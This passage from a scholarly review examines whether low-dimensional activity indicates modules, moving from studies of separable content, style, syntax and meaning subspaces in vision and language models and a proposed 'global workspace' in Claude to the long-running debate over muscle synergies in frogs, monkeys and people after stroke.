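The researchers then searched each block for the nearest neighbours of new inputs. Each of the 10,000 test images shared its style with 99 others and its content with 99 others. In Swin-Base, an image model, the style block retrieved 16.1 times as many style matches as the content block, and the content block retrieved 5.3 times as many content matches as the style block. These ratios were 7.2 and 2.6 with a rotation, and both were close to 1 with a permutation. ResNets, an older family of image models, barely separated style at any level.

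In their abstract, Saha and colleagues say that content dissociates from style, and syntax from semantics, under ablation. But they did not ablate these subspaces and measure the models' behaviour. The retrieval results show that a linear map can sort the two kinds of information into separate coordinates, not that the models use them separately. They name a behavioural test as a natural next step, such as removing the content subspace to see whether a model stops recognising objects but can still judge texture.

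Their controls support the narrower claim. Maps trained with shuffled content and style labels separated nothing. A map also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which is impossible because the content determines the category. In that experiment, nearest-neighbour retrieval of style was poor throughout, at 19 per cent for the residual and 14 and 15 per cent for the two trained blocks. These controls test the map's flexibility but not the effect of training the model, which would require a randomised network, as it does for sparse autoencoders.

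The text contains a small error that affects the interpretation of the language results. It attributes the main table to GPT-2 XL, but the caption correctly identifies the model as Pythia 410M, whose numbers in the appendix match those in the table.

| Model and map | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M, permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Pythia 410M, rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Pythia 410M, invertible map | 0.94 | 0.66 |
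| GPT-2 XL, permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-2 XL, rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 XL, invertible map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

*Scores for the single nearest neighbour, from Saha and colleagues. Each score is the advantage of the intended block over the other block, divided by the intended block's accuracy.*

In GPT-2 XL, invertible maps separate meaning from grammar much better than rotations do. In Pythia 410M, they do no better than rotations on meaning, so perpendicular subspaces may describe that model about as well. In both models, most of the gain comes from moving beyond single units. The scores for meaning also warrant caution because, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, paraphrases often share words. A block that represented only which words occur in a sentence could retrieve many paraphrases.

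### Dimensionality in continual learning

The experiments so far looked for modules in networks that had learned their tasks together. In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) built modules into some networks and trained them on one task after another. In this setting, called continual learning, a network often loses the ability to do an earlier task as it learns a later one.

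Each task required the networks to place six plants on a circular dial, once for summer and once for winter. The winter position differed from the summer position by a fixed angle, which was the task's rule. The networks learned task A, then task B with new plants, and then returned to A. The rule for B was the same as for A, slightly different, or very different. Interference was the extent to which the networks applied B's rule when they returned to A.

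One architecture had a single group of 50 tanh units. The other had two groups of 25 that shared an output layer, and one group received only the plants of task A while the other received only those of task B. Korte and colleagues also multiplied all the initial weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. They measured dimension, which could be at most 11, as the number of principal components needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance over the 12 plants.

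Small initial weights led to low-dimensional activity in both architectures. In that condition, the single network showed strong interference when the rules differed, while the modular network remained stable. With large initial weights, activity had more dimensions and the two architectures performed similarly. Korte and colleagues conclude that separate modules help mainly when activity is low-dimensional and the tasks are dissimilar.

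The modular network's stability follows largely from its design. While the network learns task B, the group of units for task A receives no input, and its activity is exactly zero because the recurrent units have no bias terms. Training therefore cannot change that group's weights or its connections to the output. Learning B can interfere with A only through the output layer's four biases. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about when a single network is vulnerable to interference, and weaker evidence about what modules do in low dimensions.

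Korte and colleagues found that the subspaces for the two tasks in the modular network were closely aligned when the tasks had the same rules and less aligned when the rules differed. But if each task activates only its own 25 units, as their equations imply, the subspaces should be perpendicular in every condition. The paper also describes the measurement as the largest angle between groups of stimuli in the main text but the smallest in the appendix. Until these discrepancies are resolved, the angles are weak evidence for a graded organisation of tasks.

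The experiment also does not isolate dimension as the cause. Korte and colleagues point out that the size of the initial weights also affects how a network learns. The two architectures had the same number of units, but the single network had 3,100 recurrent and input weights and the modular one had 1,850. The single network did worse despite having more weights, so a shortage of weights is unlikely to explain the result. When the researchers gave both groups the full input, the modular advantage shrank, which suggests that much of the benefit came from routing each task to its own units.

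The dimension count fell sharply in both architectures as the initial weights shrank. Activity was therefore low-dimensional both in a network with two separate groups of units and in a network with no such groups, so a low count alone could not show whether a network had separate groups.

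## Neuron groups and a shared workspace in language models

Two teams looked for organisation in large language models by intervening on them, much as Saha and colleagues had done with small recurrent networks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of task depend on largely different neurons. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found that many kinds of reasoning pass through one common set of directions. A single network can have both this separation between neurons and this sharing of directions.

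### The neurons behind 46 tasks

Han and colleagues tested single neurons in the feed-forward steps, so their claim concerns the strictest of the three levels of modularity, at which each function has its own units. They used 46 tasks in four domains, with 8 language tasks (such as making a verb agree with its subject), 20 formal tasks in arithmetic, logic and computer code, 9 tasks about physical events, and 9 about people's feelings, beliefs and social norms. In humans, a different brain network supports each domain, although many of the tasks have never been tested in brain scans.

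Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly and have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers kept only pairs on which the model answered both versions correctly. They then gave every neuron $i$ a score:

$$a_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt, $z_i'$ is its activation on the alternative, and $L$ is the model's preference for the original's answer over the alternative's. The first factor is large if the neuron responds to the change in the prompt, and the second is large if the answer depends on the neuron. The product estimates how far the preference would fall if $z_i'$ replaced $z_i$. Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token before the answer, summed them over all pairs, and assigned the top 0.1 per cent of neurons to the task, which was between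 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per model. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and belong to the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons the tasks share divided by the number that belong to either. Overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Using only these overlaps, a clustering algorithm sorted the tasks into groups close to the four domains.

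The separation is only partial. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their members, so by these percentages even two tasks in the same domain have only about 23 per cent of their top neurons in common, and two tasks in different domains about 6 per cent. The measured overlap of 3.0 per cent across domains is still about 60 times the 0.05 per cent expected for random sets of this size. The separation is strongest among the few most important neurons. When Han and colleagues took the top 5 per cent of neurons instead, the overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent between them.

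### Replacing the neurons

The scores are only estimates, so Han and colleagues also intervened on the neurons. They ran the model on one task and gave the neurons they had assigned to a different task the activations those neurons would have had on the alternative prompt. The table shows the resulting loss of accuracy.

| Domain | Own neurons, other tasks in the domain | Own neurons, tasks in other domains | Other domains' neurons, tasks in this domain |
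|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

*Loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six models, from Han and colleagues.*

Replacing language neurons harms language tasks and almost nothing else, while replacing reasoning neurons harms reasoning tasks and leaves language almost intact. The evidence for this separation is weakest for social reasoning, where the differences were not statistically significant. The averages could also hide pairs of domains, such as physical and social reasoning, that separate less well than the rest.

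This intervention is harsher than an ordinary ablation because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. When the researchers instead set the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to their average values, the loss within the formal domain fell from 32.9 to 8.0 points, and the loss within the physical domain fell from 14.9 to 1.8. Both losses still exceeded those in other domains. The neurons carry information that distinguishes one answer from another, but the model can often answer correctly without them.

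### Shared words, formats and answers

Tasks in one domain often use similar words and templates, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. The paired prompts remove part of this problem, because a neuron that responds only to the template has the same activation on both versions and so scores zero.

To test for shared vocabulary, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from word counts to sentence embeddings, and clustered the tasks by each measure. They scored how well each clustering matched the four domains, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Clustering by neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best text measure, sentence embeddings, scored 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. This remaining effect was 0.14 standard deviations after correcting for sentence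 embeddings and 0.38 to 0.47 after correcting for the other measures, so similarity of meaning may explain a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that handles the language tasks but fails the others. It separated language from the rest but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. They argue that GPT-2 represents the meanings of social and physical words, so if shared vocabulary alone produced the reasoning groups, they would have appeared in GPT-2 too. The comparison isn't decisive, because GPT-2 mostly preferred the same answer for both versions of a reasoning prompt, so it was barely sensitive to the contrast the scores depend on. The top 0.1 per cent of its neurons is also only about 37, which makes its overlaps noisy.

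Format remains a possible cause. Seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples, one for each possible answer, and the model must choose between those answers for a third case. Some neurons may help choose between two labels whatever the subject. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples. If the template matters, the physical tasks should overlap more with these three than with the other six social tasks, which could be checked directly.

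Similar answers may also explain why tasks share neurons, because the researchers scored neurons just before the model responds. Five of the eight language tasks depend on a choice between singular and plural, and all nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. The researchers measured how similar the prompts were, but not the answers. However, arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words used many of the same neurons, although the model writes the answers with different tokens, which is evidence against this explanation.

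### Dividing every neuron into modules

Han and colleagues chose the domains in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead let an algorithm divide the neurons of three Qwen2.5 models into modules. They recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each text in a collection of instructions, then sorted neurons and texts into $K$ pairs of groups. The algorithm maximises the product of two quantities. The first is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second, the balance score, rewards modules of similar size:

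$$B = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

where $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in module $k$.

The researchers chose the number of modules, $K$, setting it to 5, 10, 15 and 20. In the smallest model, the average activation within modules rose from 0.465 to 1.048 as $K$ rose from 5 to 20, while the balance score, $B$, fell from 67.5 to 4.2. Arithmetic explains that fall, because with $N$ neurons and $M$ texts in modules of equal size, $B$ is $NM/K^2$. Four times as many modules should therefore reduce $B$ by a factor of 16, and the measured factor is 16.1. The product of average activation and balance was highest at 5 modules and fell with each increase in $K$. None of these scores identifies 10, 15 or 20 as the number of modules in the network.

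Yu and colleagues call the modules decoupled in their title, but they required every neuron and every text to belong to exactly one module. They adopted this rule to simplify the search and suggest looking for a neuron's additional roles afterwards. Their algorithm scored higher than standard clustering methods, which shows that it maximises its objective well. However, it would return $K$ separate modules even if every neuron in the network served several functions.

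The labels have a similar weakness, since each module is named after the topic of the texts grouped with it. Such a label describes only which texts the module responds to, and even a random layer would respond in similar ways to texts that share words. A label would have better support if ablating the module made the model worse at that topic but not at others.

### Words the model is ready to say

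Gurnee and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, started from outputs instead of neurons. They took their hypothesis from global workspace theory, in which the brain has many specialised processors and a shared workspace that makes selected information available to all of them. People can usually report what is in the workspace, so the researchers looked for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word. Most of their experiments used Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5.

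For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$J_\ell$ is the effect of a small change in the activation at token $t$ on the final layer at the same or a later token $t'$, averaged over 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects that occur only in one context. Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final layer into token scores gives one vector per token in the vocabulary. The vector for "spider" is the direction in which a small push most increases the average score of "spider", now or later in the text.

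The J-space is the set of all activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative coefficients. It resembles the set of activations that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct, except that each dictionary entry corresponds to a token. It is not a subspace, because the sum of two points in the J-space may need 50 vectors. It is also not low-dimensional in the PCA sense, because in the middle layers the vectors together span most of the residual stream. In the first third of the layers, the vectors collapse into a small subspace, but they carry almost no readable content there.

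The J-space explains at most 10 per cent of the variance in any layer, after subtracting what an equal number of random vectors would explain. PCA could easily miss something this small.

### Swapping and removing concepts

The main intervention exchanges two concepts. If $V$ contains the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and $c = V^{+}h$ are the activation's coordinates along them ($V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), the new activation is

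$$h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two coordinates. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude normally answers 8. After the swap it answered 6, although neither animal's name appears in the prompt. Over 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

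Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether directions outside the J-space would work as well. For 90 prompts, they built a vector for the intermediate concept from the average activation on other prompts that imply it. The part inside the J-space held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. Most of the vector's influence on the answer therefore passed through the J-space.

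A model can also use one concept in several operations. Replacing the vector for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength. Swaps of number words often failed, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently.

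Some uses of a concept don't depend on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude processed a Spanish passage, Claude named the wrong language. When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it gave a French author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

They then removed the ten strongest J-space vectors at every token over a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero, while scores for judging sentiment and grammar and for answering multiple-choice questions hardly changed, which is only half of a double dissociation. After the removal, the model did better on mathematics problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. That fits the workspace account, although answering directly is also harder.

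### Structural signatures and criticism

By structural signatures, Gurnee and colleagues mean features of a workspace that they can measure in the network itself, apart from its effects on behaviour. They report three:

- **A band of layers.** Persistent, abstract content appears about 38 per cent of the way through the network and gives way to the next word at about 92 per cent.
- **Limited capacity.** About 25 vectors are active at once, but many of them name related things. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time across the band, and one or two in any single layer.
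- **Broadcast.** Feed-forward steps amplify the J-space vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Certain attention heads also copy these vectors from token to token. Removing the top 1 per cent of such heads cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not lower it.

The amplification is partly a result of how the researchers defined these vectors. They chose them for their effect on the output, and a direction that later layers amplify tends to have a larger effect. The experiment with attention heads is stronger evidence because it uses random heads as a control and measures a change in behaviour.

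The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, welcomed the findings but disputed parts of the analogy. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly or not at all, an effect they call ignition. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) objected that the study had not fully demonstrated this effect. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blended the input vectors of two country names. Activations in early layers followed the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the workspace band they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also note that 25 concepts would far exceed the three or four items in human working memory, though they accept that the number of distinct ideas is probably much smaller. Another difference is that a transformer has no loops within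 a single pass through its layers, whereas recurrent activity sustains the brain's workspace.

Their point about anatomy is the most relevant to modularity. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, but the J-space uses ordinary units that also carry other information. Like the Assistant Axis, it influences many outputs but has no neurons of its own. Gurnee and colleagues also say they have not shown that the processing outside the J-space consists of separate modules, as the other half of the theory predicts.

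Anthropic invited this commentary and published it with others in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### Separate writers, shared directions

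Specialised groups of neurons can write to the same directions and read from them. Suppose a network has $G$ groups and a shared space of $r$ dimensions. If $a_g$ is the activity of group $g$ and $B_g$ contains its output weights, the content of the shared space is

$$s = \sum_{g=1}^{G} B_g a_g$$

This vector has $r$ coordinates whether $G$ is 2 or 200, so we cannot infer the number of groups from the dimension of the shared space. We cannot infer it from a sparse code either, since 25 active vectors could come from one group or from many.

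An experimenter's findings then depend on what they ablate. Suppose one group of neurons computes sums, another determines whether objects float, and both write their results to the same three dimensions. Silencing the first group removes only its contribution to those dimensions and harms only arithmetic, while silencing the second harms only judgements about floating, so the neurons show a double dissociation. Removing the three dimensions harms both abilities, which makes the dimensions look like a single shared component.

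Each study's method also favoured the kind of result it found. Han and colleagues compared nearly identical prompts, which cancels whatever the prompts share, and then kept only the highest-scoring neurons. They did not examine attention heads, some of which relay the J-space between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over many texts, which selects directions that have similar effects in different contexts.

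Neither team looked for both neuron groups and a shared workspace in the same model. A study could find the neurons for each domain as Han and colleagues did, replace those neurons' activations, and hold the J-space at its original values. If the neurons affect the answer mainly by writing to the J-space, holding it fixed should restore most of the accuracy lost by replacing their activations. Language tasks would be a useful comparison. Much of what they require seems to bypass the J-space, so holding it fixed should help them less.

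## Muscle synergies in frogs, monkeys and humans

Researchers who study movement have long argued over whether low-dimensional activity reveals modules. When people walk, reach or keep their balance, a few patterns account for most of their muscle activity. Some researchers attribute these patterns to circuits in the brain and spinal cord that activate muscles in fixed groups, while others attribute them to the mechanics of the limb and the choice of task. Matthew Tresch and Anthony Jarc reviewed both positions in "The case for and against muscle synergies" (2009). "Muscle synergies in neuroscience and robotics" (2013) still found no consensus and, citing their review, described the muscle synergy hypothesis as very difficult to validate or falsify.

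### Ten muscles and two forces

Most tasks involve more muscles than they strictly need. Suppose someone pushes on a fixed handle. The force in the horizontal plane consists of only two numbers, but ten or more muscles of the arm and shoulder contribute to it. Barradas, Kutch and colleagues (2019), in *When 90% of the variance is not enough*, write the relation as

$$f = Mm$$

Here $m$ lists the activations of ten muscles, $f$ is the force, and each column of the $2 \times 10$ matrix $M$ is the force one muscle produces when fully active. Two equations cannot determine ten unknowns, so many activation patterns produce the same force, and these patterns can differ along eight dimensions.

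According to the synergy hypothesis, the nervous system simplifies the problem by setting a few amounts $c$ instead of ten separate activations:

$$m = Sc$$

Each column of $S$ is one synergy. With four synergies, the nervous system sets four numbers, the entries of $c$, and the force becomes $f = MSc$.

Recordings can fit this equation even if the nervous system does not work this way. *On neuromechanical approaches for the study of biological and robotic grasp* (2017) distinguishes prescriptive synergies, which the nervous system imposes as a strategy, from descriptive ones, which summarise regularities we would expect from any controller doing the task.

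### From electrical recordings to a number of synergies

Researchers extract synergies from electromyography (EMG), which records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on or in the muscle. Rabbi, Pizzolato and colleagues (2020), in *Non-negative matrix factorisation is the most appropriate method*, followed a typical procedure with 18 people who walked and ran. They recorded ten leg muscles 1,500 times a second, filtered out slow drifts and very fast noise, and made every value positive. Then they removed everything faster than 6 hertz to get a smooth curve for each muscle, scaled each curve to its peak, and resampled each stride to 200 points. NMF turned the resulting table $X$ into a few muscle patterns $W$ and their strengths over time $H$.

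The usual measure of fit is the variance accounted for (VAF):

$$\text{VAF} = 1 - \frac{\lVert X - WH \rVert^2}{\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

Researchers add synergies until the variance accounted for (VAF) passes a cut-off, often 90 per cent. In this study, three synergies were enough to pass 85 per cent.

A cut-off of 90 per cent is less strict than it sounds, because the denominator includes each muscle's average activity. If that average is twice the standard deviation, a single pattern of constant strength accounts for 80 per cent. The synergies then need to reproduce only half of the variation around the average to reach 90 per cent.

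Rabbi and colleagues also found that NMF accounted for more of the muscle activity in walking than PCA did. But three principal components plus the average activity always fit the data at least as well as three NMF patterns, so the difference must come from how they made the comparison, perhaps because they left out the average.

The number of synergies depends on the cut-off. *Enhancing Knee Joint Proprioception in Healthy Adults Through Exergame Training* (2026) reports the counts at three cut-offs for 1,054 exercise movements by 14 people.

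| Cut-off | 3 synergies | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 3 | 98 | 787 | 166 |
| 85% | 3 | 29 | 342 | 682 | 0 |
| 80% | 4 | 115 | 683 | 252 | 0 |

*Number of movements that needed each number of synergies, from "Enhancing Knee Joint Proprioception". The middle row adds up to 1,056, two more than the number of movements.*

The researchers chose a threshold of 85 per cent, often found six synergies, and took this as a sign of stable underlying structure. With a threshold of 80 per cent, they would mostly have found five.

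Smoothing can also lower the count, because it removes differences in timing between muscles. A curve with no frequencies above 6 hertz has only about 12 independent values per second.

Experimenters can rarely record every muscle, so they also have to choose which ones to record. Steele, Tresch and Perreault (2013), in *The number and choice of muscles impact the results*, studied the effect of this choice with a computer model of the arm pushing without moving, since a model gives the activity of every muscle. Both the number and the choice of muscles changed the synergies. *Modularity in motor control* (2015) therefore advises caution when researchers have recorded only a small subset of muscles.

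### Synergies without a neural source

Kutch and Valero-Cuevas (2012), in *Challenges and New Approaches to Proving the Existence of Muscle Synergies*, showed that synergies can appear even if the nervous system controls every muscle separately. They first considered experiments in which someone pushes or pulls a limb and records how the muscles respond. A limb has far fewer joints than muscles, so the changes in muscle length are low-dimensional. If $\Delta\theta$ lists the changes in joint angle, the changes in length are

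$$\Delta \ell = R\,\Delta\theta$$

where $R$ contains the leverage of each muscle at each joint. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas then assumed that each muscle resists being stretched, independently of the others, and stays silent when it shortens.

A calculation shows how few dimensions result. Suppose the experimenter pushes the limb by a small, fixed distance in every direction $\alpha$ of a plane. Muscle $i$ stretches most in some direction $\varphi_i$, and its activity is proportional to $\max(0, \cos(\alpha - \varphi_i))$. This curve is the sum of a constant and a series of waves:

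$$\max(0, \cos x) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos x + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2x - \dots$$

The first wave has a variance of $1/8$, out of a total of $1/4 - 1/\pi^2$, so it accounts for 84 per cent. Every muscle's first wave is a mixture of $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$. Two components therefore account for at least 84 per cent of the variance, and four for at least 99 per cent, regardless of the number of muscles or the directions they respond to.

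Kutch and Valero-Cuevas tested the idea on index fingers from cadavers, in which no nervous system coordinates the muscles. Motors kept each of the seven tendons under a tension of 5 newtons while an experimenter moved the finger. From the measured changes in length, the researchers computed the EMG that independent muscles would have produced. Two principal components accounted for more than 80 per cent of its variance in every specimen and posture.

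They then used a model of the leg with 44 muscles to show that independent muscles on the same skeleton can produce synergies that fit muscle activity across postures. Five components from one posture of the model rebuilt more than 80 per cent of each muscle's activity over a wide range of other postures. Such a fit is commonly taken to mean that synergies must come from the nervous system, but this result shows that it can arise without neural synergies.

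In the second case, the fingertip pushes without moving. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas measured the force that each tendon produced at the fingertip, then calculated every activation pattern that would produce a given force in each of 16 directions, whether or not a nervous system would choose it. Even so, as few as two components could account for more than 80 per cent of the variation in seven muscles. They compare this ratio of components to muscles (2 for 7, or 0.29) with published ratios of synergies to muscles for human reaching (5 for 19, or 0.26) and posture (6 for 16, or 0.38). The comparison is loose because such ratios depend on the cut-off for the variation explained.

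This second explanation is weaker for the leg. In a model with 14 leg muscles, it took seven components to reach 80 per cent. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas acknowledge that very low-dimensional EMG from a leg pushing without moving would go beyond what mechanics predicts. To rule out a mechanical origin, they suggest that experimenters compare their data with a model of the particular limb and task, or have people produce every force the limb is capable of, though the second would be exhausting for the participants.

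### Synergies from saving effort

Economy of effort is another possible source. Sharif Razavian, Mehrabi and McPhee (2015), in *A model-based approach to predict muscle synergies using optimization*, worked through a model of the elbow with seven muscles. Suppose muscle $i$ produces a torque of $h_i$ per unit of activation $a_i$. The most economical way to produce a total torque $T$ is to minimise

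$$\sum_i a_i^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i h_i a_i = T, \quad a_i \ge 0$$

The muscles that pull the wrong way stay silent, and each of the others receives

$$a_i = \frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j^2}\,T$$

where the sum runs over the muscles that pull the right way. The ratio of any two of these activations is $h_i/h_j$, whatever the torque. A muscle that is twice as effective as another will always be twice as active, so someone who recorded this elbow in one posture would find two perfect synergies, one for bending and one for straightening. The number of synergies follows from the task, and no two muscles share any wiring.

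The same reasoning extends to walking. *Task constraints and minimization of muscle effort* (2014) calculated the activity of 43 muscles that would produce a normal gait with the least effort, and found a small number of synergies. The researchers compared four of them with synergies another team had measured in healthy walkers, and the correlations across eight muscles ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. When they extracted the synergies from only a subset of the muscles, the correlations ranged from 0.70 to 0.92, with one rising from 0.66 to 0.92. The choice of muscles therefore affects how well two sets of synergies seem to agree.

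Movement can be economical and still be built from modules. Sharif Razavian and colleagues suggest that evolution or learning may have found economical patterns of muscle activity, which the nervous system then stored as synergies. If so, recordings of ordinary, economical movement cannot distinguish stored patterns from ones the nervous system works out afresh each time.

In *Muscle Coordination Is Habitual Rather than Optimal*, de Rugy, Loeb and Carroll (2012) estimated the forces at a joint from EMG in real time so they could simulate changes in the limb's mechanics. People largely kept their habitual muscle patterns, contrary to the predictions of optimal control. This counts against the idea that the nervous system computes the pattern that takes the least effort afresh each time, but a habit need not consist of a few reusable muscle groups. According to "Modularity in motor control",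 de Rugy and other colleagues also argued that rebuilding muscle activity from synergies inevitably causes substantial errors in the resulting force.

### Counts across tasks and after a stroke

Defenders of neural modules often reply that the same synergies appear in different tasks. *Generalizability of muscle synergies in isometric force generation versus point-to-point reaching* (2023) reports that pushing and reaching shared some synergies, and presents this as support for a neural basis. The leg model weakens this reply, because its purely mechanical synergies also carried over from one condition to another.

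*Flexible Recruitments of Fundamental Muscle Synergies in the Trunk and Lower Limbs* (2021), a larger survey of movements, has a similar weakness. It recorded 26 muscles during 24 tasks and found 13 groups of synergies. Nearly every synergy from a single task resembled one of the 13, or a combination of them, with a similarity above 0.75. But a similarity that high is easy to reach if a combination can draw on all 13 patterns. A random direction in 26 dimensions has a typical cosine of $\sqrt{13/26}$, or 0.71, with its closest match in a 13-dimensional subspace. Muscle patterns would score higher than that by chance, because they are never negative and so already resemble each other.

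The number of synergies also changes with the task, even in the same people. Ortega-Auriol, Byblow and colleagues (2025), in *The role of muscle synergies and task constraints*, recorded 16 arm and shoulder muscles in nine people who had had a stroke and 15 who had not. In the first task, participants pushed a fixed handle in 26 directions. In the second, they reached for a button in the same 26 directions. The third was the Fugl-Meyer assessment, a clinical test of varied arm movements. The researchers applied NMF to each task separately, with a cut-off of 90 per cent.

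| Group | Pushing | Reaching | Clinical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stroke | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| Stroke | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |

*Average number of synergies per person, from Ortega-Auriol and colleagues. Only five of the nine people with a stroke completed the pushing task.*

People without a stroke had more than twice as many synergies in the clinical test as in pushing. Their nervous systems had not changed between tasks, so the number of synergies in one task is not the number of modules in the person. Ortega-Auriol and colleagues suggest that a constrained task recruits only some of the available synergies. The results would also fit if the task determined the number of synergies, because the study varied the task without separating neural causes from mechanical ones. *Fatigue Influences the Recruitment, but Not Structure, of Muscle Synergies* (2018) had noted a similar pattern across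 earlier studies, with two synergies for movements in one plane and six for movements in several planes and directions.

Among the people with a stroke, those with better clinical scores had more synergies. A score 10 points higher went with 0.9 more synergies, and the score accounted for half of the variation between people in the number of synergies. Damage to the nervous system may have merged or removed modules. However, someone who can't perform a movement also produces less varied muscle activity, which would lower the count even in a system without modules.

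Other studies found that strokes in the cortex leave some or most synergies intact, as expected if the synergies reside in the spinal cord or brainstem. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas suggest instead that the synergies researchers found in a person's affected and unaffected arms are similar because the two arms have nearly the same bones and muscles, and so the same mechanical constraints.

### Stimulating the spinal cord and cortex

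Direct stimulation of the nervous system avoids the problem of task constraints because the animal isn't performing a task. Much of the direct evidence for modules comes from the frog's spinal cord. Tresch, Philippe Saltiel and Emilio Bizzi described synergies in frogs in a 1999 paper on how the spinal cord constructs movement. In 2003, Andrea d'Avella, Saltiel and Bizzi extended the approach to frogs' natural behaviour.

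*Muscle synergies evoked by microstimulation are preferentially encoded during behavior* (Overduin, d'Avella and colleagues, 2014) reviews the experiments that followed. Chemical stimulation at different points in a frog's spinal cord produces a small set of muscle patterns, and neighbouring points tend to produce related ones. In frogs whose spinal cords have been surgically disconnected from the brain, some spinal neurons follow the activity of whole synergies more closely than that of single muscles. When experimenters stimulate two points at once, the resulting forces are approximately the sum of the forces from each point alone. This is what one would expect if the spinal cord contained units that the brain can combine. According to Kutch and Valero-Cuevas, the main uncertainty is whether stimulation can evoke every muscle pattern the animal can produce. If it cannot, the experiments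 would undercount the patterns.

Overduin and colleagues looked for similar units in the motor cortex of two macaques. They implanted electrodes in 15 arm and hand muscles in the first monkey and 19 in the second. The monkeys reached for 25 objects of different shapes and sizes, grasped them and carried them to another place. In separate trials, they stimulated 33 points in the cortex of the first monkey and 13 in that of the second, for up to half a second at a time. With a cut-off of 95 per cent, muscle activity during stimulation yielded seven synergies in the first monkey and six in the second, while activity during grasping yielded ten and eight. Six of the seven stimulation synergies in the first monkey, and all six in the second, had a counterpart in grasping.

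The correspondence is good evidence that the grasping synergies are not just a product of the grasping task, but mechanics may still have played a part. Stimulation moved the hand towards a particular posture, which stretched some muscles and could have set off reflexes in them. In the second monkey, the 13 stimulation points could also produce at most 13 distinct average patterns, whatever the cortex contains.

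The study's new analysis covered 94 neurons recorded at the stimulated points during grasping. For each neuron, the researchers found the grasping synergy whose activity it followed most closely, then checked whether stimulating the same point mainly produced that synergy. It did for 26 neurons, or 28 per cent, compared with the 17 per cent expected if all six synergies were equally likely.

That comparison may be too generous, because chance is one in six only if either the stimulated synergies or the synergies that the neurons follow are spread evenly. In the first monkey, stimulation at the sites of 66 of the 83 neurons mainly produced one of three synergies. If the synergies that the neurons followed were distributed in the same way, in both monkeys, about 24 per cent would match by chance, and 26 matches out of 94 (about 28 per cent) would not be clearly higher. Reshuffling the neurons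 among the sites would show whether the match exceeds chance. Even if it does, most of the neurons followed a different synergy from the one that stimulation produced. Overduin and colleagues suggest that those neurons may represent other quantities, such as position or force, and that the current reached many more cells than the ones recorded.

### Virtual surgery

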